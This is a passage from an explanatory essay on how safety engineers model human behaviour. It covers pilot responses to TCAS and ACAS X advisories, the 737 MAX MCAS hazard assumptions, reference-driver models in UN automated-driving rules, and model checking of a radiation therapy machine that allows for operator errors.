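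Some of the pilots who went the wrong way had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that they didn't need to comply. In clear weather, American controllers often let pilots keep their distance by eye. Kuchar and Drumm accept that a decision not to comply may be reasonable, but point out that manoeuvring against an advisory risks the kind of vertical chase that happened at Überlingen.

Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, had far more data. They selected 80,955 encounters, recorded by a network of American radars between 2008 and 2016, in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a response if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, a much easier standard than the one TCAS uses in its projections. Pilots still met it only 56 percent of the time, with a rate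 of 77 percent for descend advisories and 44 percent for climb advisories.

Pilots were least likely to respond when the advisory reversed their vertical direction, for example by telling them to climb while they were descending. They followed only 29 percent of these advisories, partly because almost half came during approaches to parallel runways, where pilots followed 7 percent. On these approaches, pilots can often see the aircraft beside them, and a climb would usually mean abandoning the landing. Elsewhere they followed 47 percent, compared with about 68 percent of advisories that did not reverse their direction.

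Londner and Moss warn that a pilot who ignores an advisory is often safe. They cite an analysis of American radar data in which 51 percent of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, and 12 percent came during parallel approaches. American crews may disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and stay clear of it, or if they believe that complying would be dangerous. A response rate of 56 percent therefore doesn't mean TCAS fails in the other 44 percent of dangerous encounters.

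American flying habits probably don't fully explain non-compliance either. A 2009 Eurocontrol study cited by Londner and Moss put compliance with climb and descend advisories in Europe at 59 percent. Kuchar and Drumm thought that greater use of visual separation in the United States partly explained why advisories were about ten times as frequent around Boston as around European airports. If visual separation also explained most of the non-compliance, one would expect European crews to comply much more than 59 percent of the time.

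### From response rates to collision risk

Engineers measure the benefit of a collision-avoidance system with the risk ratio:

risk ratio = (probability of a near-collision with the system) / (probability of a near-collision without it).

A near-collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The risk ratio is the risk of a near-collision with the system divided by the risk without it. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of European encounters between two aircraft with TCAS, the ratio was about 0.02 if both crews responded properly, a fifty-fold reduction in risk, but 0.23 if one crew did not respond, only about a four-fold reduction.

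Late responses also raise the risk ratio. Kuchar and Drumm describe simulations of Global Hawk, a large military drone whose pilot sits on the ground and receives the advisories over a radio link. The ratio rose sharply once the total response delay exceeded 10 to 15 seconds, especially at low altitude. With long enough delays, TCAS could make a collision more likely than it would be without the system, because a late response to a reversal can move the aircraft the wrong way.

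Safety studies usually start from a standard pilot defined by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency. According to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, this pilot responds to a first advisory after 5 seconds and to later ones after 2.5 seconds, and accelerates at 0.25 or 0.35 g. To account for pilots who don't respond, studies have combined simulations in which both crews respond with simulations in which only one does. Stroeve objects that this omits encounters in which neither crew responds.

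A rough calculation suggests that the omission could be serious. Suppose that each crew responds 56 percent of the time, independently of the other. Both then respond in 31 percent of encounters, one responds in 49 percent, and neither responds in 19 percent. If TCAS makes no difference when neither responds, the overall risk ratio is

0.31 × 0.02 + 0.49 × 0.23 + 0.19 × 1 ≈ 0.31.

More than half of this comes from encounters in which neither crew responds. The result is only an illustration, because 56 percent is an average over mostly harmless encounters.

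Londner and Moss tested the effect of the human model by running four models of pilot response on the same set of almost 4 million simulated encounters. In the simplest, pilots always respond. In the second, they respond with 86 percent probability in every encounter. In the third, the probability is 66 percent if the first advisory requiring a change of vertical speed is to climb or descend, and 100 percent otherwise. The fourth and most detailed model keeps the 100 percent but replaces the 66 percent with a probability that depends on the aircraft's vertical speed, its distance from the other aircraft, whether the advisory is to climb or descend, and whether it reverses the aircraft's direction.

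The estimated risk ratio rose at every step. The last two models have the same average response rate, so the increase between them comes only from which encounters get a response. The fixed rate of 66 percent overstated how often pilots respond in the encounters where a response would have helped most. This is the covariance effect described earlier.

Testing with a uniform response rate can also lead designers to choose the wrong advisory. Londner and Moss give the example of an encounter in which a descent would be safer if pilots always complied, but pilots are more likely to follow an instruction to climb. The climb could then be the better advisory, but designers would not discover this if their tests assumed that pilots follow both instructions equally often.

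Even the study's most detailed pilot model probably overstates or understates the risk. In the model, pilots who respond always do so after exactly five seconds and at 0.25 g, although few pilots in Boston met that standard. Pilots also follow every advisory in encounters that don't begin with a climb or descend advisory. Both assumptions make TCAS look safer than it is. On the other hand, the response rates come from encounters that were mostly safe, while the simulated encounters were dangerous by design. A pilot who ignores an advisory because the other aircraft is visibly 500 feet below might well obey it in an emergency, so the model's response rates may be too low, which would make TCAS look less safe than it is. Dangerous encounters are so rare that radar data can't easily show how pilots respond in them.

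Stroeve simulated both TCAS and its intended successor, ACAS Xa, with varying pilot performance and sensor errors. Differences in pilot performance affected the results much more than the choice of system did in these simulations.

### ACAS X and the choice of a pilot

ACAS Xa is the airliner version of ACAS X, a family of systems developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, whereas ACAS X looks up its advisories in a large table that an optimisation program calculated in advance. The program uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next situation after each possible advisory. It assigns penalties to bad outcomes, works backwards from the end of an encounter, and records which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

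In the version that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer studied, a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and a first alert a penalty of 0.01. Leaving aside the smaller penalties, the program therefore issues an alert only if it calculates that the alert would reduce the probability of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. That calculation requires a prediction of how the pilot will respond, so the model of the pilot affects when the system issues an alert and what it advises.

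They optimised three versions of the system, each for a different pilot:

- The predictable pilot always follows every advisory in the same way.
- The distractible pilot has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow a first advisory, which gives an average delay of five seconds. If the advisory changes, this pilot takes up the new one with probability 1/4 and otherwise follows neither.
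- The persistent pilot responds to a first advisory like the distractible one. If the advisory changes after that, this pilot keeps following the old one with probability 3/4.

They then tested each version, along with TCAS 7.1, with all three pilots on half a million simulated encounters. The table gives near-collisions per 100,000 encounters.

| Pilot in the test | Optimised for predictable pilot | Optimised for distractible pilot | Optimised for persistent pilot | TCAS 7.1 |
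|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Distractible | 14.0 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 26.9 |
| Persistent | 9.3 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 20.6 |

The version optimised for the predictable pilot had 142 percent more near-collisions with the distractible pilot and 61 percent more with the persistent one. The other two versions were much less affected by the change of pilot. A team that tested only with the predictable pilot would have had no reason to prefer them, because the version optimised for that pilot did at least as well as either. The version for the distractible pilot needed only slightly more alerts to achieve its extra robustness, alerting in 12.9 percent of encounters instead of 11.5 percent, and its near-collision rate with the predictable pilot was practically the same.

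The optimised system also estimates whether the pilot is following its advisory. Each second it compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speeds expected if the pilot is complying and if not, and updates the probability of each. This extends the correction proposed after Überlingen, which switches between two projections, by weighting the system's options according to the probability that the pilot is responding.

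These results show robustness only to the three pilots in the study. None of them deliberately flies against a first advisory, though 24 percent of pilots in Boston did. The researchers chose the one-in-six chance to reproduce the conventional five-second average, rather than by fitting the model to radar data.

Stroeve points out that the published standard for ACAS Xa sets out 362 algorithms over 489 pages but omits the decision model and penalty settings that produced the table. An outsider can therefore test the advisories, but can't learn from the standard which model of the pilot they were optimised for. Stroeve also warns that designers tune these systems by repeated simulation, which may bias the design towards the simulator's assumptions. Stroeve therefore argues that certifying authorities should test the systems with methods sufficiently independent of those used to design them.

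### What the proofs about ACAS X assume

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, set out to prove when the advice from ACAS X is safe. The table that ACAS X uses to choose its advice divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions, too many to verify directly. So they used the laws of motion to work out where each advisory is safe, proved the result with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and compared it with the table.

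Their reasoning starts with the weakest response that still counts as following the advisory. Suppose that an aircraft is climbing at speed v when the pilot receives an instruction to climb at v* or faster, and that the pilot accelerates at the minimum rate a. In the simplest version, in which the pilot reacts at once, the height gained after time t is

vt + ½at², until the aircraft reaches v* at time (v* − v)/a,

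v*t − (v* − v)²/(2a), from then on.

A pilot who accelerates harder or climbs faster will be above this path. The advisory is therefore safe if, at every moment, the other aircraft is either more than 500 feet to the side of the path or more than 100 feet below it. The theorem states that if every advisory meets this condition when the system issues it, no near-collision occurs, however the pilot complies. Later versions of the proof add the reaction time, a third dimension, and advisories that are safe only because a later one can correct them.

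The guarantee covers any pilot who responds to an ordinary first advisory within 5 seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g or more until reaching the target speed. For a strengthened advisory, the limits are 3 seconds and a third of g. The guarantee also assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and direction, both horizontally and vertically.

In Boston, only about one climb response in eight met the conditions for a first advisory. The delay, acceleration and target speed are symbols in the proof, so engineers can insert other values to cover some of the other responses, but not those of pilots who went the wrong way. If engineers allow ten seconds instead of five, the theorem still holds, but fewer situations count as safe.

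Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the table in the current version of ACAS X and found that its advice conflicted with the theorem in some cases. A pilot could then follow the advisory within the assumed limits and still come too close to the other aircraft. These conflicts aren't always mistakes in the table, because the designers deliberately accept some risk to avoid distracting pilots with constant alerts, and the optimisation minimises an average penalty, whereas the theorem covers the worst case. But the comparison also exposed behaviour the researchers hadn't expected, particularly when they considered whether a later advisory could still correct an earlier one. The conflicts are useful to the designers because they appear even if the pilot does everything the standard model requires.

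Engineers have to repeat much of this work whenever they change a model. Prebet and Platzer (2026) show in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* how to transfer a proof from one version of a model to another. They applied their method to the simplest ACAS X theorem, replacing its definition of a safe region with an equivalent one that a computer on an aircraft can check quickly. This took 16 proof commands, down from more than 200. Shorter proofs make it easier to keep a guarantee up to date as the software changes, but they don't make its assumptions about pilots more accurate.

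The assumption that the other aircraft flies straight is a serious weakness, because its crew may also be trying to avoid a collision. At Überlingen, both aircraft changed their vertical speed after the first advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The proof has to cover even the other pilot's least helpful manoeuvres within stated limits, though it does not assume that the pilot is hostile.

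The earlier theorem covers every compliant response by the pilot who receives the advisory, provided the other aircraft flies straight. The game theorem allows the other aircraft any permitted manoeuvre, but guarantees only that the pilot has at least one strategy that works. Cleaveland and colleagues explain that they could not prove that every choice of acceleration works, because this is false if the pilot isn't paying attention.

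In the main version for vertical manoeuvres, the strategy requires the pilot to accelerate at the usual minimum plus the other aircraft's maximum acceleration. If that aircraft can accelerate at 0.25 g, the pilot has to accelerate at 0.5 g, twice the usual minimum. ACAS X displays a target vertical speed but not the required acceleration, so pilots would need to learn this some other way. The strategy also allows no time for the pilot to react. A separate proof allows the other aircraft to change its horizontal speed and direction, but not to turn round completely.

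The earlier theorem excludes the DHL crew's situation at Überlingen, where the other aircraft descended alongside them. The game could cover it, as long as the crew began in a safe region and could accelerate harder than the Russian aircraft. But the game assumes a pilot who reacts instantly and always chooses the right acceleration, while the theorem assumes a slower pilot who follows a standard procedure. Radar data can show how often pilots respond as the theorem assumes. They can't be expected to follow the game's winning strategy unless they have trained for it or the aircraft flies it automatically.

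## Assumed reaction times in aircraft certification and automated driving

Regulators also rely on models of human behaviour when they decide whether a machine may be used. If a manufacturer is allowed to assume that pilots will quickly correct a failure, it can classify the failure as less dangerous and do less to prevent it. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. Rules for automated cars instead use a model of a human driver as the standard that the machine has to match.

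### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose went down.

MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It started when a single sensor measured an angle of attack above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released them. To stop it permanently, they had to use two cutout switches between the seats.

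In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, contrasts this design with the MCAS Boeing had built for a military tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the control column. The tanker's safety therefore depended much less on how quickly its pilots diagnosed a fault.

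### The pilot in the hazard assessment

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers consider how each function could fail and classify the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The classification determines how much protection the design needs. On the scale regulators commonly use, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and a single fault must not be able to cause it. Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major.

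The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both crash investigations, reviewed this decision in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). According to the report, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the failure and could counteract it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised, and that if the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise a "runaway stabilizer" and use the cutout switches. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

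The NTSB does not give the assumed reaction time in seconds, but ThePrint, reporting on the Indonesian investigation, says that Boeing assumed pilots would take one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) examines the timing assumptions separately. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019), the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's engineers had considered only three seconds of MCAS operation, which moves the stabiliser 0.81 degrees, and had not considered repeated activations.

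This seems to conflict with Boeing's statement to the NTSB that its simulator tests covered MCAS operation up to the 2.5-degree maximum. Both could be true if the simulated fault could reach 2.5 degrees but the analysis assumed a pilot would stop it after three seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the full movement takes a little over nine seconds. The first MCAS activations on the accident flights lasted nine and ten seconds, so the stabiliser probably moved about three times as far as the three-second assumption allowed.

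Boeing had evidence that pilots could react more slowly than assumed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS operation in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic".

The mistaken assumption about pilots' responses also affected the design. It led Boeing to underestimate the risk, and because its assessment did not rate the failure as hazardous, the rules did not require backup features such as a second sensor. Such features would have made pilots' reaction times much less important.

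### Alerts that the simulator tests left out

To test how pilots would respond, Boeing's engineers made the simulator's stabiliser move as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this movement in a real aircraft, so they left out the fault's other effects.

On the Lion Air flight that crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed on March 10, 2019, the difference was about 59 degrees. On both flights, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started around take-off. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's, and warnings alerted the pilots to the mismatch. MCAS activated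 only after the pilots retracted the flaps, when they were already dealing with several apparent problems, each with its own checklist.

The Lion Air crew countered the first movement with the switches on the control wheel. MCAS started again and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Another Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They used the cutout switches, but ThePrint reports that they took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS. They worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed, mismatched altitude readings and a runaway stabiliser, and landed safely.

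The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them soon after the second MCAS activation. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, they briefly moved the stabiliser electrically, which suggests they had turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later. The FAA had described the cutout procedure in an emergency directive after the first crash, but knowing it was not enough when the crew used it late.

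None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Assuming a longer reaction time would have improved the human model, but the model would still have represented a pilot who recognises the right problem and then corrects it. It could not represent a crew that starts with the airspeed checklist because the most noticeable warnings concern airspeed. The model was misspecified, and a simulator test with the full set of warnings might have revealed this.

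### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. It left judgement of the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. It noted that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond appropriately if, among other conditions, the manufacturers had designed the warnings and controls to minimise errors. Boeing had not tested how the full combination of warnings would affect pilots, so it had little evidence that it met this condition.

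All seven recommendations were addressed to the FAA. Two were that it should make manufacturers reconsider any safety assessment that relied on pilots acting immediately and correctly, first for the MAX and then for all other large airliners. Manufacturers would have to include in the assessment every alert that could accompany the failure, and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary. Another was that the FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem.

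Two more recommendations were that the FAA develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, with help from industry and human-factors experts, and then make these methods part of certification. The last two were for design standards for tools that show pilots which action is most urgent, and then for a requirement to install such tools. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that there was no way to evaluate the probability of human error for a particular design.

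### Other causes of the crashes

The mistaken assumption explains why Boeing thought unintended MCAS operation was manageable, and partly explains why it accepted a design that depended on one sensor. It does not explain the false sensor readings. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) reports that a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was wrongly calibrated, and that maintenance staff had not properly documented the problems on earlier flights. The Indonesian investigators also criticised the accident crew's training and coordination. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that they listed nine contributing factors in all.

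A light that should have warned of disagreement between the sensors did not work on the Lion Air aircraft, because a software error made it depend on a separate option that the airline had not bought. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and did not update some certification documents after it extended the system in 2016. The House committee thought the FAA would probably have examined MCAS much more closely if it had fully understood the system.

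The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in the information from Boeing but no breach of the rules. A manufacturer could apparently follow the FAA's guidance on pilots and still produce an aircraft that real pilots could not reliably control after a single sensor failed.

### Changes to the aircraft and the law

Boeing redesigned MCAS to rely less on the pilot. According to Boeing, it now starts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes the nose down too far for pilots to override it with the control column. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried out the new procedures with airline crews of varying experience before the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The FAA also required simulator training for MAX pilots.

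In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. When a manufacturer significantly changes an existing airliner design, it must use realistic pilot response times in its safety assessment and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment. The act does not specify a response time in seconds. It also required newly certified airliners to have a modern system for ranking alerts. Congress later exempted the remaining versions of the MAX from the alerting requirement, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stick-shaker warning.

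The FAA adopted new rules for system safety assessments in August 2024, mainly to make the criteria uniform across an aircraft's systems and to reduce the danger from hidden equipment failures. Much of the detailed work on pilots has come from manufacturers. A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the recommendations made after the crashes and made 15 of its own, including on pilot response time. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists two methods published since, one for predicting crew errors (December 2024) and one for choosing representative pilots for certification tests (December 2025). The choice of pilots matters because a manufacturer's test pilots may recognise a fault much faster than an ordinary crew would.

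### The competent and careful driver

Hazard assessments for aircraft use a model of human behaviour to predict what pilots will do after a failure. In automated driving, regulators use one to decide which collisions an automated system should be able to avoid. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h without the driver steering or braking. Such a system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. Manufacturers and authorities can decide which collisions are preventable by simulating how a "competent and careful human driver" would have performed.

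The regulation offers two models of this driver as guidance. When another car cuts in, the first model works as follows:

- The driver perceives a risk once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
- Evaluating the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and a further 0.75 seconds pass before the driver starts to brake.
- The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds.
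- Braking reaches its full strength of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, after another 0.6 seconds.

The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both cars. It brakes in proportion to the danger, so it can slow down gently before an emergency develops.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in front of an American driver. They reconstructed each incident, removed the driver's braking, and let each model drive instead. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision.

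The first model braked in 34 incidents, and in 27 of these it braked later than the real driver. Its median delay relative to the real drivers was half a second. It crashed in three incidents. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, but the model did not start reacting until the car had drifted 0.375 metres, and then took its usual 1.15 seconds to react. The second model avoided every collision, but typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the real drivers. In one incident it braked for a car still two lanes away.

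Studying near-crashes makes the real drivers look better, because an incident counts as a near-crash only if the driver avoided a collision. However, only three of the 685 incidents the researchers sampled from were crashes, so the effect is probably small. The researchers also left out incidents in which distraction had contributed, but the drivers were younger than average. Olleja and colleagues think the drivers were about as safe as average, or less safe. If so, a driver who deserves to be called competent and careful should have braked earlier than they did, not half a second later.

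### How a weak reference driver makes a car look safe

The slower the reference driver, the more collisions count as unpreventable. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second when a car doing 20 metres per second cuts in ahead of it, so that the gap closes by 10 metres every second. With the first model's timing and braking, the driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a collision, while a driver who reacts half a second sooner needs only about 16 metres.

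If the gap is 18 metres, the faster driver avoids the collision but the reference driver does not. An automated car that crashes in this situation has done no worse than the reference driver, so an authority that relied on the model alone would excuse the crash. The regulation also requires a car to avoid any collision it can safely avoid, and sets an expectation that automated systems will prevent some collisions that people could not. But these provisions are harder to test than a comparison with a simulated driver.

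A reference driver that is too good causes the opposite error. The Fuzzy Safety Model may slow down when a neighbouring car drifts slightly, and so have enough room to avoid a collision when that car suddenly changes lanes. A collision in that situation will count as preventable even if no reasonable person would have braked for the drift. The test is then too strict, which is safer for the public but could keep a useful system off the road.

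Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has developed a reference driver called NIEON that is never impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. Its reaction time varies with how quickly evidence emerges that another road user is behaving unexpectedly, so it responds faster to a sudden swerve than to a gradual one. This addresses the problem that caused the first UN model's three crashes.

In 2022 Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo tested NIEON in simulations of 16 fatal crashes from Arizona, in place of a driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. NIEON prevented 62.5 percent of the collisions, and Waymo's software prevented 75 percent. The difference is two crashes, which is weak evidence that the software is better than an attentive person. But NIEON is a demanding standard, because no real driver is attentive all the time. The same software would presumably have looked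 better against a reference driver who was sometimes distracted.

### The rules in 2026

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), such systems must at least match a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also show that their simulations are credible and monitor their vehicles in use. This monitoring could reveal errors in a reference driver that approval tests missed.

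UN Regulation 185, one of the rules, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It is still in a six-month objection period that began on July 30, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026). UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

The draft guidance on the new rules, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and does not prescribe a reaction time. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no single method is presumed better. This flexibility lets manufacturers use a better model than those in Regulation 157, but it could also let them choose a reference driver that their cars easily beat. Authorities could guard against this by asking for tests on real near-crashes, as Olleja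 and colleagues recommend. In the United States, federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the road safety regulator announced work on updating it in July 2026.

### Reaction time in a safe following distance

Formal proofs about automated driving also use reaction times. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule defines how far a car must stay behind the one in front to stop in time, even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can.

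Let v be the follower's speed and u the leader's. During the reaction time ρ, the worst-case follower is still accelerating at a, so it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b or harder, while the leader brakes at no more than B. The minimum distance is the follower's total stopping distance minus the leader's:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. If a person is driving the car behind and reacts in one second,

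d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 56.5 metres.

If the person takes two seconds,

d = 40 + 4 + 24²/8 − 20²/16 = 91 metres.

The extra second adds 34.5 metres. The following car would cover 20 of those metres at its original speed. The other 14.5 metres come from the assumption that it keeps accelerating and so has to brake from a higher speed.

If a driver who takes two seconds to react follows at 56.5 metres, and every other quantity has the worst value the formula allows, the car will hit the stationary car ahead at about 60 km/h. But the formula can still give a safe distance when its reaction time is too short, because its cautious assumptions about other quantities can compensate. For example, a driver who takes two seconds to react but doesn't accelerate during that time, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs only about 48 metres. Nobody should rely on this compensation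 without data on all the quantities together.

Engineers can measure and control an automated car's reaction time, so the formula works best when the automated car is behind. When a person is behind, the automated car can't enforce the distance. A driver following the common two-second rule would leave a gap of only 40 metres at this speed, less than either result. RSS deals with this by assigning responsibility. If all cars follow the rules, no collisions occur, and if a driver breaks them by following too closely, the automated car is not to blame for being hit. This is weaker than a guarantee that the car won't be in a crash.

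An automated car can still depend less on the driver behind by braking gently when it has the choice. If it brakes at 4 instead of 8 metres per second squared, the driver with a two-second reaction time needs a gap of 66 metres instead of 91.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The NTSB found that this safety driver had been looking at a mobile phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

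Uber's software depended on an attentive safety driver. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and never identified her as a pedestrian. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent emergency braking after false alarms, assuming that the safety driver would deal with any real emergency. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

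The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to supervise its safety drivers or to counter automation complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two employees per car to one. A second employee might have noticed the phone. As with the MAX, designers had left out automatic protection because they expected a person to act.

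The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* raises the same concern about newer UN rules for driver assistance, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel while remaining legally responsible for the car. The council warns that drivers who have been monitoring the car for a long time may have to intervene within a fraction of a second.

Regulation 157 depends less on the driver's attention, because the automated system has to handle emergencies by itself while it is active. If the driver doesn't respond to the system's request to take over, it has to stop the car.

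## Formal proofs with task models, cognitive architectures and human error rates

A reaction time can be enough to model a driver who only has to brake. But the result of operating a medical device depends on which keys the operator presses and in what order, so proving such a device safe requires a model of the whole procedure, including the ways people depart from it.

### A task model for a radiation machine

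*A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) describes a language for such procedures, the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), and a program that translates it for a model checker. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) applies EOFM to a radiation therapy machine that loosely resembles the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s.

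It has an electron mode for shallow tissue and an X-ray mode for deeper tissue. The X-ray mode uses about 100 times the beam current, so a metal spreader has to move into the beam to weaken it and spread it out. An X-ray treatment without the spreader can kill the patient.

The analyst first writes the operator's task as a tree, in which activities divide into smaller activities and finally into single actions, such as pressing a key. Conditions on each activity determine when it can start, when it can repeat and when it is complete. Each branch also has one of nine rules for combining its parts, for example that all of them must happen in order, or that exactly one must happen. For the radiation machine there are three activities:

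- To select the mode, the operator presses X for X-rays or E for electrons, according to the prescription.
- To confirm it, the operator presses Enter if the screen shows the right treatment, and Up to go back if it doesn't.
- To fire the beam, the operator waits until the screen shows that the beam is ready, then presses B.

The translation program turns every activity and action into a variable that can be ready, executing or done. The analyst combines the result with models of the screen and keyboard, the machinery behind them, and the operator's mission, which here is the prescribed treatment. In the model of the machinery, the spreader moves as soon as the operator selects a mode, but the beam takes a while to switch between its two power levels.

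The last ingredient is the property to check. With G for "at every moment" and ¬ for "not", it is

G ¬(the beam fires, and its power is at the X-ray level, and the spreader is out of place).

The model checker searched all 1,648 reachable states in 0.9 seconds and found no violation. If the operator follows the procedure perfectly, the machine never gives an unshielded X-ray.

### Letting the operator make mistakes

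To add errors, Bolton and colleagues used a classification by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who sorted errors by what an observer would see rather than by their causes. Their program replaces every action in the tree with a small structure that lets the modelled operator perform the correct action, skip it, repeat it, or perform any other available action before it, after it or instead of it. A counter tracks the number of errors, up to a maximum, k, set by the analyst. Swapping two neighbouring steps counts as two errors, so a check with k = 1 does not cover it.

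With k = 1, the model checker found a violation after 44 seconds. The counterexample runs as follows:

1. The patient needs electrons, but the operator presses X by mistake. The spreader moves into place and the beam goes to X-ray power.
2. The operator sees the wrong treatment on the screen, presses Up to go back, and presses E. The spreader moves out, but the beam is still at X-ray power.
3. The operator confirms the electron treatment. The beam becomes ready before its power has dropped.
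4. The operator presses B, and the beam fires at X-ray power without the spreader.

Only the first key press was a mistake. The operator noticed it and corrected it properly, and the correction exposed the fault. The Therac-25 had a very similar fault.

The check without operator errors missed this fault because the model fixes the prescription at the start, so an operator who makes no mistakes has no reason to change modes. But if a doctor changed the prescription from X-rays to electrons after the operator had pressed X, the operator could press the same keys without making an error. The first proof therefore assumed both that operators would make no mistakes and that doctors would not change the prescription after the start.

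Bolton and colleagues changed the machine so that the beam becomes ready only when its power is at the right level. The new design passed with k = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

### Safe for up to four errors

Let H_k be the set of operators who depart from the procedure at most k times in a run of the model, each time by skipping an action, repeating it or performing a different one. In the notation used earlier, the result for the redesigned machine is

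for every h in H₄, M ∥ E ∥ h never fires an unshielded X-ray.

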